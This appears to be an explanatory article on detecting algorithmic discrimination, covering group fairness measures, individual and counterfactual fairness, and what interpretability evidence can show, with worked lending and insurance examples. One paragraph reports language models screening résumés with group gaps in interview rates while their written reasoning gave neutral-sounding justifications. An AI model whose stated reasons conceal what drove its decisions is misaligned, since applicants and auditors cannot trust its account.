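# Detecting algorithmic discrimination with interpretability evidence

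## What algorithmic discrimination is and what evidence of it looks like

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when a computer system that makes or informs decisions about people treats some of them unfairly because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Lenders, employers, universities, courts and hospitals use such systems. Many of the systems rely on machine learning. For example, a program might derive the rule for approving a loan from records of past loans, rather than following one that a person wrote. The resulting model is a mathematical function that takes in facts about a person and returns a score or a decision.

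A model can learn to discriminate from those records without anyone intending it. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School. Its builders derived it from years of decisions by human assessors, who had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. Applicants whose first language was not English made more of these mistakes, so the program came to link race, birthplace and address with rejection. Even after the English of non-native speakers had improved, the program could still reject an excellent candidate because of their birthplace.

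To show that something like this is happening, someone has to find out what information the model bases its decisions on. Interpretability, a branch of machine learning research, tries to do this with methods that range from highlighting parts of an image to editing a model's internal calculations. How much this evidence can prove depends first on what counts as discrimination.

### Protected characteristics, proxies and unawareness

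A protected characteristic is an attribute for which unequal treatment is illegal or at least suspect. The list differs from law to law. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates consumer lending. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and having exercised one's rights under consumer credit law.

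Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts members of a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Both definitions follow the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin. The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a real case of indirect discrimination. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, used a procedure that was neutral on its face, but its checks fell disproportionately on students with a non-European migration background. Indirect discrimination can stay hidden from both the organisation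 and the victim, according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025).

Not every law forbids both. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, the US credit act no longer prohibits neutral criteria just because they have unequal effects. Two organisations challenged this reading in court in October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' counsel.

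Neutral-looking rules can discriminate through proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about a protected characteristic. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a lending algorithm that ignores race but turns people down because of the high school they attended. Another example is a program for recommending promotions that discriminates by sex because it marks employees down for taking more paternity leave. Lawyers call it masking when a company picks a proxy on purpose to hide discrimination. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes accidental proxy discrimination as probably more common than masking.

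The most obvious remedy for algorithmic discrimination is unawareness, which means leaving the protected characteristic out of a model's inputs and treating the result as fair. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this ineffective because other features, known as proxies, encode the same information. Sometimes one feature is enough, such as a first name on a résumé, but more often many weak ones add up. For example, if a feature's average differs by a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size, guessing a person's group from that feature alone succeeds about 54% of the time. With a hundred independent features of the same strength, the best guess is right 84% of the time, and with four hundred, 98%. A browsing history contains far more than four hundred items, though they are hardly independent. A model trained on such data can reconstruct most of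 the information its builders removed.

### Measuring a gap between groups

Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applications from group *a* and 45 of 100 from group *b*. The outcome gap is the difference between two groups in how often they receive a particular decision, here 15 percentage points.

Write $A$ for the protected characteristic and $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval. Demographic parity is the requirement that the outcome gap be zero:

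$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

The lender violates it. The size of the violation can be measured as the difference between the two rates, which is 15 points, or as their ratio, which is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American disparate impact law, sets a minimum of 0.8 for this ratio, as Carey and Wu (2022) explain in *The Fairness Field Guide*, so the lender fails. The same lender would pass a rule that allowed a difference of up to 20 points. The sample is also small, with 100 applicants in each group, so a 95% confidence interval for the underlying difference runs from about 1 point to about 29.

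Demographic parity takes no account of who would pay the money back. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, build their objections on that. A lender could reach parity by choosing carefully in one group and handing out loans at random in the other. And if repayment rates differ between the groups, parity rules out even a lender with perfect foresight. Their alternative, equality of opportunity, compares only the people who would repay, written $Y=1$:

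$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a,\, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b,\, Y=1)$$

The two measures can differ substantially. Suppose 80 of the applicants in group *a* would repay and 60 of those in group *b* would. The lender's 60 approvals in group *a* include 56 of the 80, and its 45 approvals in group *b* include 42 of the 60. The lender thus approves 70% of the applicants who would repay in each group, which satisfies equality of opportunity exactly, but the outcome gap is 15 points. If the lender had approved all the applicants who would repay and no others, the gap would have been 20 points.

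A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. The lender fails this test because it approves 4 of the 20 future defaulters in group *a* (20%) and 3 of the 40 in group *b* (7.5%). In practice, nobody could calculate these rates with much confidence, because a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

### Three models behind one table

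None of these measures reveals how the lender's model arrived at 60 and 45. At least three quite different models could have done it.

Suppose two groups of applicants have the same distribution of credit scores, with 60 people in each group scoring above 600 and 45 above 650. Three models each approve 60 people from group *a* and 45 from group *b*. The first uses race, and requires a score above 600 from group *a* and above 650 from group *b*. The second ignores race and approves everyone from certain postcodes. The third uses only income and approves everyone who earns more than 30,000 a year.

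The model that uses race clearly discriminates directly. The postcode model might be masking or accidental indirect discrimination, or it might be justified if postcodes help predict repayment in a way that no less harmful feature does. The income model is the hardest to judge. Makhlouf and colleagues call a feature an explanatory variable if its correlation with the protected characteristic is legitimate, so that a gap it accounts for is acceptable. Whether income qualifies is a question about lending and how incomes came to differ, and the approval table contains no evidence on it.

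An auditor with the full file on every applicant could easily tell these toy models apart by checking whether approvals follow postcode or income. This is harder with real models, which combine many correlated inputs, and an auditor may have only each person's group, score and repayment record. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary worlds to prove that it can be impossible to distinguish such models with only this information.

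In one, a person's group $A$ is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the available features are $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_1$ gives the group away, as the language spoken at home might, so that $X_1 = A$. $X_2$ is a record of financial behaviour: 1 for people who will repay, −1 for people who will not, plus random noise from a normal distribution. Repayment $Y$, also coded as 1 or −1, depends on the group through

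$$\Pr(Y=y \mid A=a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ay}}$$

so 88% of one group repay and 12% of the other. The most accurate score is then $R = X_1 + X_2$, which awards points for belonging to the group with the better record.

In the other world the only feature is $X_3$, say income. Incomes differ between the groups, but once income is known the group adds nothing:

$$\Pr(Y=y \mid X_3=x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2xy}}$$

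The most accurate score here is $R = X_3$. Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of income so that group, score and repayment have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. Every test computed from those three quantities therefore gives the same result for a score that profiles people by group and a score that uses only their income. Data on more applicants would not distinguish the two cases, and neither would the feature values alone, because a single dataset could contain all three features with $X_3$ always equal to $X_1 + X_2$. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what the features mean and what causes what.

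The proof covers a large share of output audits, which are tests that examine only a model's decisions, not its workings. It does not cover audits that allow invented applicants, because the auditor can then change only the language an applicant speaks at home and see whether the score changes.

### Kinds of evidence and three questions for them

Interpretability evidence is supposed to distinguish cases that an approval table does not. Two of the six kinds that matter here, matched pairs and stated reasons, use only a model's outputs, but both are relevant to what the model relies on.

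| Evidence | What it is | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A picture that colours the parts of an image which most affected a classifier's output | Usually its parameters (the numbers it learned in training); for some methods, many repeated queries |
| Feature score | A number for how much one input feature contributed to a decision | Repeated queries and some typical data; parameters make it faster |
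| Matched pair | Two inputs identical except for a signal of a protected characteristic, such as a name | Permission to submit inputs and see the decisions |
| Stated reasons | The explanation that a language model writes alongside its decision | The text it produces |
| Measurement of activations | A check on whether the numbers computed between input and output carry the characteristic | Parameters, or a developer willing to run the check |
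| Change to activations | An edit to those numbers, followed by a look at whether the decision changes | The same, with the ability to intervene while the model runs |

What outsiders can learn about a system depends largely on their access to it. A rejected applicant typically sees one decision and perhaps a reason. A researcher can send a commercial model thousands of matched pairs but cannot inspect its internals.

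*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examines both the outputs and the activations of language models asked to screen résumés. In realistic settings, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black candidates and of female candidates, while the models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications. Commercial models such as GPT-4o showed such gaps in their outputs, but the reported edits to activations concern models whose parameters anyone can download. In one experiment, the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni network, which, like the lender's postcode, carries other information too, since a college also signals prestige and region. The best evidence that race influenced the decisions was that the gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralised activation patterns for race, which they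 had identified on a separate dataset.

For any kind of evidence, we need to ask whether the model encodes the protected characteristic, whether it uses that characteristic, and whether the use is unfair.

A model encodes a characteristic if one can recover that characteristic from the model's activations. This criterion is easy to meet. A language model that reads a loan application with a name on it may well encode the applicant's likely sex, because names carry that information and the model learned from text full of names, but it could still base its decision on income alone.

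A model uses information about the characteristic if changing or removing that information would change its decision. Showing this requires an intervention, either on the input, as with a matched pair, or on the activations. The result can depend on where one intervenes. In the lender's postcode model, changing the race recorded on the form has no effect, but changing the postcode may change the decision.

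A model can use a protected attribute without being unfair. The CFPB rule, for example, lets a statistically sound credit-scoring system use age, as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. A model can also be unfair without using race. Carey and Wu describe a tool that American health systems applied to roughly 200 million people a year to select patients for extra care. Only 17.7% of the patients it selected were Black, and correcting the bias would have raised the figure to 46.5%. The tool predicted patients' costs and treated them as a measure of illness, although Black patients, who face more barriers to care, generally cost less. A search for race inside such a model could find nothing, because the fault lies in the choice of what to predict.

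So the last question needs a standard from outside the model. Group measures are one kind, but as Carey and Wu point out, they protect only the average member of a group, and a particular applicant may want to know about her own case. Two definitions address the individual. Fairness through awareness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar decisions for people who are similar for the task at hand. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that the decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another group.

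## Fairness through awareness, or treating similar people similarly

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) sets out the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions. Its main example came from a newspaper report about online credit card advertising. A tracking network sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments by their browsing, location and shopping, and a card company used a visitor's segment to choose which card to show first. Members of a minority could therefore be shown worse offers without anyone asking about their race.

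### The Lipschitz condition

The definition covers systems that decide partly by chance. Such a system, $M$, gives each person $x$ a probability distribution $M(x)$ over the possible outcomes, for example an 80% chance of approval and a 20% chance of refusal. A similarity metric $d(x,y)$ gives the distance between two people for the task, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A second function, $D$, measures the distance between two distributions. The system is fair if every pair of people satisfies

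$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It means that treatment may not differ by more than the people do.

One choice for $D$ is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences in the probability of each outcome $a$ and halves the sum:

$$D_{\mathrm{tv}}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a}|P(a)-Q(a)|$$

If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, the total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{tv}}$ is the difference between two people's chances of approval. Suppose two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, and the lender approves one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.6. Then $D_{\mathrm{tv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2$, which is twice the permitted difference. If the first applicant's chance stays at 0.8, the second applicant's must be between 0.7 and 0.9.

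Total variation gives little weight to large relative differences in rare outcomes. If one person has a 3% chance of seeing the best card and another has a 1% chance, the difference is 2 percentage points, although the first person is three times as likely to see it. Dwork and colleagues therefore also consider a second measure, the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's probabilities for any outcome. In this example it would be about 1.1.

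The condition is hard to use without randomness. A system that gives every applicant a definite yes or no can only produce a $D_{\mathrm{tv}}$ of 0 or 1, so the condition requires any two people less than 1 apart to get the same answer. If applicants vary continuously, small steps connect the best to the worst, and everyone has to get the same answer, as Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* An auditor can avoid this by applying the condition to the score behind the decision, but two people with nearly equal scores can still get different decisions if the cut-off falls between them.

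### What the decision-maker still gets to choose

Many different systems can satisfy the same metric, and a system that treats everyone identically satisfies any metric. If the metric compares people by creditworthiness, for example, one advertiser can target people with good credit and another can target people with bad credit.

Among the compliant systems, the decision-maker picks the one that costs it least. If $L(x,a)$ is its loss from giving person $x$ outcome $a$, the problem is

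$$\min_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim M(x)}\, L(x,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(M(x),M(y)) \le d(x,y)\ \text{ for all } x,y$$

The unknowns are the probabilities in $M$. With either measure of distance, the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

Suppose again that two applicants are at distance 0.1. The lender expects to earn 100 by approving the first and to lose 50 by approving the second, so without the condition it would approve the first and refuse the second. Under the condition, its best policy is to approve the first for certain and the second with probability 0.9, for an expected profit of 55. But if it expected to lose 150 on the second applicant, it would do best to refuse that applicant and approve the first with probability only 0.1, which satisfies the condition by treating both applicants badly.

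Dwork and colleagues deliberately have different parties supply the two inputs. The company supplies the losses, and they expect an outside body, such as a regulator or a civil rights organisation, to supply the metric.

### Parity for groups, unfairness to people

They also give three examples in which demographic parity holds but individuals suffer obvious unfairness.

In the first, one minority community steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the rest of society does the opposite. An employer that wants talent and knows only the majority's habits recruits people who studied economics. It may hire the same share of each group, but it hires the less talented members of the minority because it ignores group membership. A good metric would use group membership and put the minority's engineers close to the majority's economists.

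The second example is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a minority so that it can later point to their poor record. In a milder version, auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, and the firm takes less care to invite the best of them.

In the third, an advertiser shows a product to minority members who are likely to want it and to an equal share of other people who are very unlikely to want it. Exposure is equal, but nearly everyone who clicks belongs to the minority, so the advertiser can infer membership from a click.

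### How large an outcome gap can be

The Lipschitz condition applies to pairs, but it also limits the outcome gap between groups. The limit depends on the Earthmover distance, which treats each group as a pile of earth spread over the possible kinds of applicant. It is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times the distance it travels:

$$d_{\mathrm{EM}}(S,T) = \min_{h \ge 0} \sum_{x,y} h(x,y)\,d(x,y)$$

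Here $h(x,y)$ is the share moved from $x$ to $y$, and the moves must turn group $S$'s distribution into group $T$'s. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with total variation as $D$, no system that satisfies the condition can have an outcome gap larger than $d_{\mathrm{EM}}(S,T)$. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some system that satisfies the condition has a gap of exactly $d_{\mathrm{EM}}(S,T)$. The upper limit follows from matching members of the two groups so that the average distance between them is as small as possible, which makes that average $d_{\mathrm{EM}}(S,T)$. Each matched pair's chances differ by at most their distance, so the group averages differ by at most the average distance.

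For example, suppose applicants are either strong or weak, and the two types are 0.4 apart. In group *a* 70% are strong, and in group *b* 40% are. To make one group match the other, we must move 30% of its applicants a distance of 0.4, so the Earthmover distance is 0.12 and the gap in approval rates cannot exceed 12 points. A lender reaches this limit if it approves strong applicants with probability 0.9 and weak ones with probability 0.5, which gives average approval rates of 78% and 66%.

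This makes group statistics useful evidence about individuals. If a lender's true outcome gap between these groups were 15 points, the lender must have treated some pair of applicants more differently than the metric allows, although the gap alone would not reveal which pair. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues that the two kinds of fairness are not fundamentally in conflict, and Eva's *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* shows that the Lipschitz condition is closely related to a criterion for group fairness.

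However, the theorem offers little protection if the metric places two groups far apart. Dwork and colleagues describe such a case, illustrated here with a population of 1,000. A minority has 100 members, of whom 90 have low credit scores. Among the other 900 people, 90 have low scores. The metric puts low scorers far from high scorers, so the Lipschitz condition allows a bank to show them different advertisements. A hostile bank can show low scorers something so unpleasant that they leave. This drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else without violating the condition. One remedy in the paper is to require demographic parity and relax the Lipschitz condition between the groups while keeping it within each.

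That case matters for the paper's list of six discriminatory practices that the definition should prevent:

- giving members of a group worse outcomes explicitly because of their membership
- testing for something practically equivalent to membership, such as a pattern in months of browsing
- redlining, or denying financial services to neighbourhoods because the residents are mostly poor or people of colour
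- cutting off any segment of customers in which the group is over-represented
- choosing the wrong members of the group, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy
- "reverse tokenism", in which a bank turns down one outstanding majority applicant so that it can deny having refused anyone because of race

The hostile bank is doing the fourth of these. The definition prevents it only if the metric puts the people in that segment close enough to the other customers.

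### What an investigator has to show

To prove unfairness under this definition, an investigator needs a metric and a pair of people whose treatment differs by more than the distance between them under that metric. Ben-David and colleagues consider a notion of fairness individual if every violation can be shown with a small set of people, here two, and remains a violation however everyone else is treated. Their example is a rejected university applicant who can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades.

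The definition does not identify which of two similar people was mistreated. If two similar applicants have chances of 0.8 and 0.6, the second applicant's chance may be too low or the first's too high. A plaintiff has to show harm, so Ben-David and colleagues would also rank the outcomes and count the person with the worse outcome as mistreated.

Measuring the chances may also take many runs. If a system decides at random, as a language model may when it samples its answers, one decision per person reveals little. With observed approval rates of 80% and 60%, an investigator would need about 150 runs per applicant before a 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded the permitted 10 points. Someone with access to the model's parameters can sometimes check all similar pairs at once. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) computes bounds on how differently a network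 can treat any two people within a given distance, and a low enough bound proves that no violating pair exists.

Showing that a model uses race is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that it is unfair under this definition. A model that uses race may still be fair, because race may change a decision by less than the metric allows, or may correct an error, as in the example of the engineers and economists. Likewise, activations that encode race do not count against a model whose decisions respect the metric. A model can also be unfair without using race. For example, a lender that looks only at postcodes can give very different answers to two people who are equally likely to repay.

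A violation need not involve a protected characteristic. The two applicants in the example, with chances of 0.8 and 0.6, could both be white men of the same age, and the lender would still have treated one of them unfairly. To show discrimination, an investigator also has to connect the violations to group membership. Ben-David and colleagues suggest doing this by measuring how the harm from such pairs falls on different groups.

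Interpretability can still help with the search. If a feature score suggests that a model relies heavily on postcodes, the investigator knows to compare applicants who live in different places. The metric can also use information that the model never received, such as race or later repayment records.

### Taking the metric from the model

Since a good metric is hard to find, an auditor could derive one from the model itself, though this cannot work for the last layer. A neural network turns each applicant into a list of activations, and the metric would be the distance between these lists. Applicants whom the network processes in similar ways end up close together.

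Suppose the network turns its final activations $h(x)$ into an approval probability with weights $w$ and the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that $p(x) = \sigma(w\cdot h(x))$. The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is never more than 1/4. Two probabilities therefore differ by at most a quarter of the difference between the inputs to the sigmoid:

$$|p(x)-p(y)| \le \tfrac{1}{4}\,|w\cdot(h(x)-h(y))| \le \frac{\lVert w\rVert}{4}\,\lVert h(x)-h(y)\rVert$$

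The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the auditor defines $d(x,y)$ as the right-hand side, the Lipschitz condition holds for every pair of applicants and every model of this form.

Even a model that decides by race alone passes this test. Let $h$ be 1 for members of one group and −1 for the other, with $w = 2$. The model approves 88% of the first group and 12% of the second. That difference of 0.76 is less than the distance between any two members of different groups, which is $(2/4)\times 2 = 1$. The model passes because the distance between people is measured in the same layer that separates them by race.

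The test still fails without the factor $\lVert w\rVert/4$, because an engineer could multiply the activations by 10 and divide the weights by 10, which would change no decision but would make everyone ten times as far apart. Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020) note something similar in *Abstracting Fairness*. They observe that every yes-or-no classifier induces a crude metric, with distance 0 between people who get the same decision and distance 1 between people who do not. A classifier always satisfies its own induced metric, so that metric is only worth using if the classifier is already fair.

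A better idea is to remove the protected characteristic from the activations before measuring distance. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) do this in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. They collect groups of examples that should count as comparable, estimate the directions along which the examples in each group differ, and ignore those directions:

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{(h(x)-h(y))^{\top}(I-P)\,(h(x)-h(y))}$$

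where $P$ is the projection onto the ignored directions. In the example above, the only direction is race. Removing it puts everyone at distance 0, and the difference of 76 points becomes a clear violation.

*SenSeI* (2020) applies the method to BERT, a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Its experiments use groups of sentences that differ in features such as gendered pronouns or words for identities, and one of its metrics ignores 25 directions. The results depend on which differences people thought to include. If every altered sentence swaps a pronoun, for example, the metric may still treat graduates of a women's college as a distinct kind of applicant. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* takes a broader approach, finding its directions by predicting the protected characteristic from all the other features. This has a drawback too, because if income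 predicts race, the metric also ignores part of the difference in income. Whether it should do so is the same moral question that the explanatory variables in the previous section raised.

### Who decides who is similar

The philosopher Fleisher (2021) argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that all the moral judgments are made in choosing the similarity metric. He compares two universities. One trains its admissions system on past decisions that favoured white applicants, and the system predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Both systems use race, and each treats similar applicants similarly under some metric. Choosing a metric that rules out the first system and allows the second requires already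 knowing which uses of race are fair. The method of ignored directions does not avoid this problem, since it would rule out both.

Fleisher also objects that a system can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair, for instance by rejecting every applicant to a university. This objection matters less for discrimination, because the rejected applicants can rightly complain of unfairness, but not that someone else was treated better because of race.

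Dwork and colleagues agree that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They argue that institutions already use metrics, such as credit scores, and should publish them so that people can debate and revise them. Publication would help, but existing scores can also be flawed. The American health tool described in the previous section used predicted cost as a measure of illness, and under that metric its treatment of Black patients would have looked fair.

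The same problem arises in insurance. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, suggest that a customer's risk score, or expected loss, could serve as a natural metric. But an insurer that sets its premiums equal to its own risk scores would automatically pass a test based on that metric, just as a network does with its last layer. Their test instead uses a general-purpose distance over customers' non-protected features. For each customer, it finds the nearest other customer and divides the difference in their premiums by the distance between them.

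Others have tried to learn the metric from people. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes a fair-minded judge who can recognise similarity without being able to define it. Most of the questions are easy ones, such as whether *a* is more like *b* or *c*. A few ask for an actual distance. The method picks a representative person $r$, ranks everyone by distance from $r$, and estimates the distance between two people as

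$$d_r(x,y) = |d(r,x) - d(r,y)|$$

By the triangle inequality, this estimate never exceeds the true distance, so a system that satisfies the estimate also satisfies the true metric. That is ideal for building a fair system but less suitable for proving unfairness, because an apparent violation may not be real. For example, two applicants who are both 0.5 from $r$ get an estimated distance of 0, although they could be as much as 1 apart. An investigator needs an upper limit on the distance instead, and can get one by asking judges directly about the pair in question, which is a much smaller job than building a metric for everybody.

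Newer methods allow for the mistakes real judges make. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses only the easy questions and assumes that judges err more often when the two distances are close. In tests on artificial data and on real records of employment, credit card default and diabetes, a classifier trained to be fair under the learned metric was almost equally fair under the true one. The true metrics were generated at random and the judges' answers were simulated, so the tests show that the method can recover a metric from judges whose errors are random. But Fleisher worries that people share systematic biases, which asking more people does not average out.

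In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 Americans 14 pairs of defendants with similar criminal records. An AI model had labelled one defendant in each pair low-risk and the other high-risk. Some participants saw only the criminal records, and others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. Participants called the different labels fair in 54% of ratings with records alone, 56% with race, 58% with age and 54% with sex, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a metric for this task should include age and sex but not race. The ratings alone hardly support that, but the paper also relies on legal arguments and on written comments in which participants often used age, but never race, to justify the different labels. Participants accepted opposite labels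 in more than half of the ratings, even though the researchers had selected the defendants for being alike. Either the participants saw differences that the researchers' measure missed, or they did not think that similar defendants must get similar labels.

Fleisher's most fundamental objection is that some values have no common scale. Bridget and Claire are university applicants with the same grades and the same test score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the committee cannot choose between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still cannot choose. If we represent each applicant by her distance from an ideal student, Bridget's distance must equal Claire's both before and after the retake, even though the retake moved Claire closer to the ideal. No set of numbers can satisfy all three conditions.

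Ilvento also describes a version in which judges may call a comparison too close to decide. This would handle a 20-point improvement on a test, but not a case where the committee remained torn after a much larger one. But an investigator rarely needs a complete metric. Claire's chances should be nearly the same with 1300 as with 1320, and an investigator can see this without settling how Bridget compares with Claire. Fleisher accepts that clear violations are evidence of unfairness, and his objections count mainly against treating a system as fair because it has passed a fairness test.

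Judging fairness with interpretability tools still requires a judgement about similarity. *Abstracting Fairness* considers an expert who can examine a yes-or-no classifier in its context, such as the causal model that counterfactual fairness uses in place of a metric, and reliably recognise whether it is fair. Under some assumptions, one can in principle recover a rough similarity metric from the expert's verdicts, though only by inefficient brute force. So if interpretability tools ever let people tell fair models from unfair ones, those people will be relying on a view of who is similar to whom, whether or not they write it down.

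## Counterfactual fairness, or the same decision had the person belonged to another group

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) compares each person with a hypothetical version of themselves in another group, rather than with other people, so it does not need a similarity metric. It is hard to work out what else about the person would have been different. If a woman who applies for a loan had been born a man, she might have had the same talents but a different job, income and first name. The paper uses a causal model to decide which facts change and which stay the same.

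### The causal model and the definition

The model has three parts, $(U, V, F)$. $V$ contains the observable variables, such as a person's group, test score and income. $U$ contains background variables, such as talent or luck, which nothing in $V$ causes. $F$ contains one function for each observable variable, known as its structural equation, which calculates the variable from its direct causes:

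$$V_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, U_{\mathrm{pa}_i})$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i$ (short for "parents") stands for the observable variables that directly cause $V_i$, and $U_{\mathrm{pa}_i}$ stands for the background variables that directly cause it. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a graph without loops. A variable's descendants are the variables you can reach from it by following the arrows.

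Someone who knew all of a person's background variables could calculate everything else about them, in this world or in one where their group was different. In practice the background variables are hidden, so the calculation takes three steps, which come from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer the likely values of the background variables from what is known about the person.
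2. Action: replace the equation for the protected characteristic with a different fixed value.
3. Prediction: recalculate everything that depends on the protected characteristic, with the background variables as inferred.

Write $\hat{Y}_g$ for the prediction that these steps produce when the group is $g$. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features $x$ and group $a$, every possible prediction $y$ and every other group $a'$,

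$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a}=y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid x, a)$$

For the same person, the left side is the chance of prediction $y$ as things are, and the right side is the chance after we change the person's group and use the equations to recompute everything that depends on it. A weaker rule would require only that the average prediction stay the same if everyone changed group. Kusner and colleagues reject this rule because it would allow a model to strongly favour half of the people and strongly disfavour the other half.

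The easiest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that are not descendants of the protected characteristic. Kusner and colleagues prove that this works: changing a person's group doesn't change those variables, so it doesn't change a prediction based only on them. This allows some odd inputs, such as the race of a loan applicant's mother, which is a cause of the applicant's race and not a descendant of it. Kusner and colleagues respond that the lender should then usually treat the mother's race as a protected characteristic too.

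Consistent with the lemma, a fair model can use descendants of the protected characteristic if their effects cancel out, and sometimes it needs the characteristic itself to cancel them.

### The red car

Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

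Suppose the group $A$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and aggressiveness $U$ is independent of $A$, with mean 0 and variance 1. The preference for red is $X = A + U$, and the true risk, relative to the average driver, is $Y = 2U$. The insurer can observe $A$ and $X$ but not $U$.

If the insurer leaves race out, the best linear model has slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{2}{0.25+1} = 1.6$$

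and the model is $1.6X - 0.8$. If the insurer includes race, the best model is $2X - 2A$, which equals $2U$ and so predicts the risk exactly. The table shows what both models predict for a driver in group 0 with $U = 0.5$, whose true risk is 1.

| | Actual driver | Group changed, $X$ follows | Group changed, $X$ held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group $A$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for red $X$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
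| Model without race, $1.6X - 0.8$ | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Model with race, $2X - 2A$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The model without race is unfair. Its prediction for any driver in group 0 would be 1.6 higher had the driver belonged to group 1, and on average it rates group 1 as 1.6 riskier, although the groups are equally safe. The model with race is fair because it uses race to subtract the part of the preference for red that has nothing to do with aggression. A feature score would pick up this use of race, even though it makes the model fair.

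The last column shows a misleading shortcut, flipping the protected characteristic while keeping everything else fixed. The unfair model passes this test because race is not one of its inputs, while the fair model fails. These results are wrong because the test compares two different drivers. Someone in group 1 with $X = 0.5$ must have $U = -0.5$, so he is calmer than the original driver and deserves a lower premium. Matched pairs also hold the rest of an application fixed, so they need the same caution.

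Researchers still use this shortcut. *CAFP* (2026), a method for correcting finished models, runs a model once with each value of the protected characteristic and averages the two predictions, as an approximation to counterfactual fairness. Applied to the fair insurance model, this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2X-2A) + (2X-2(1-A))\big] = 2X - 1$$

which changes by 2 when the group changes and $X$ follows. The correction would turn a fair model into one that is less fair than the model without race.

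Including race does not always make a model fair. Suppose members of group 1 did have more accidents, perhaps because of bad roads in segregated neighbourhoods, so that $Y = 2U + A$. The best model would then be $2X - A$. It predicts perfectly, but its prediction would change by 1 if the driver belonged to the other group. To be counterfactually fair, the insurer would have to predict $2U$ and accept some error.

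In *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues admit that a fair prediction of loan defaults addresses the underlying injustice only indirectly. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, asks in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) whether a loan helps a business owner if prejudiced customers are likely to ruin the business. Silva suggests that society should share the risk of such loans, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks.

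### Three levels of assumption and the law school study

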